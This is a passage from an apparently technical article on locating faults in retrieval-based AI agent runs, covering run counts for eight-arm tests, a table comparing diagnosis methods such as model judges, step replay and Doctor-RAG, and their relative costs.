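with the error rates written as fractions. For clear requests and 50 runs per arm, the margin is about 18 points, so an observed interaction of 12 could easily be chance. With 200 runs per arm, or 1,600 in total, it is about 9 points. The three-way interaction of 6 points would still have a margin of 14, and reducing that to 5 would take about 1,650 runs per arm.

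These calculations treat every run as independent, but runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so forty tasks with five runs each provide less information than 200 different tasks. Developers should therefore calculate the interaction for each task and base the margin on how much it varies between tasks.

The developers also have to decide whether to keep the retrieved documents the same in every arm. If the system searches again in each arm, the test includes the effect of a summary that omits the contractor, which may lead the system to different documents. If the developers supply the same documents each time, they measure only how the model uses those documents. Recording which warranty terms the system used would also provide the number missing from the earlier worked example, the chance that the system finds the right terms after the summary has lost the qualifier.

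The error rates apply to runs where a fault is present and don't measure how often faults occur. A large interaction between a lost qualifier in a summary and a strong distractor matters little if the two rarely occur together. Developers need a sample of ordinary runs to find out how common each combination is.

### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | Needs the right answer? | Needs the full trace? | Needs re-runs? | Cost | What it can miss |
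|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads the failed run | No, but it helps | Yes | No | Low | An early omission that shows only later |
| Replay with a corrected step | Yes, to judge the outcome | Yes, and a system that can restart midway | Yes | High | Two faults that each cause failure alone |
| Diagnosis and repair | Yes, in Doctor-RAG | Yes | From the faulty step onward | Less time than a full rerun | A lossy summary, mistaken for a failed search |
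| Step scoring | Only for training labels | Only the steps so far | No | Training, then one model call per step | A sound step based on an incomplete summary |
| Changing one input | Yes | No | Yes, in two arms | Many runs | Faults that do harm only together |
| Eight arms | Yes | No, but it helps explain results | Yes, in all eight arms | Four times as many runs as two arms | Faults that the test doesn't include |

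Xia and colleagues give an idea of how the first two methods differ in cost. On the short runs, a single judge cost $0.03, AgentLocate cost $0.06 and AgenTracer cost $2.28. The AgentLocate and AgenTracer figures include training. AgenTracer took almost two hours and AgentLocate took about five minutes.

It therefore makes sense to have a model read the trace first, and then to replay only the few steps it suspects. Because these models are poor at spotting early faults, developers should also replay any step that shortens a document, even if the model doesn't suspect it. They can replay the run with the full document in place of the summary without knowing what the summary left out.

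Tests before release depend on someone choosing the right tasks. If no test pump came from an outside contractor, the 24-month summary would give the right answer every time and would appear harmless in all eight arms.
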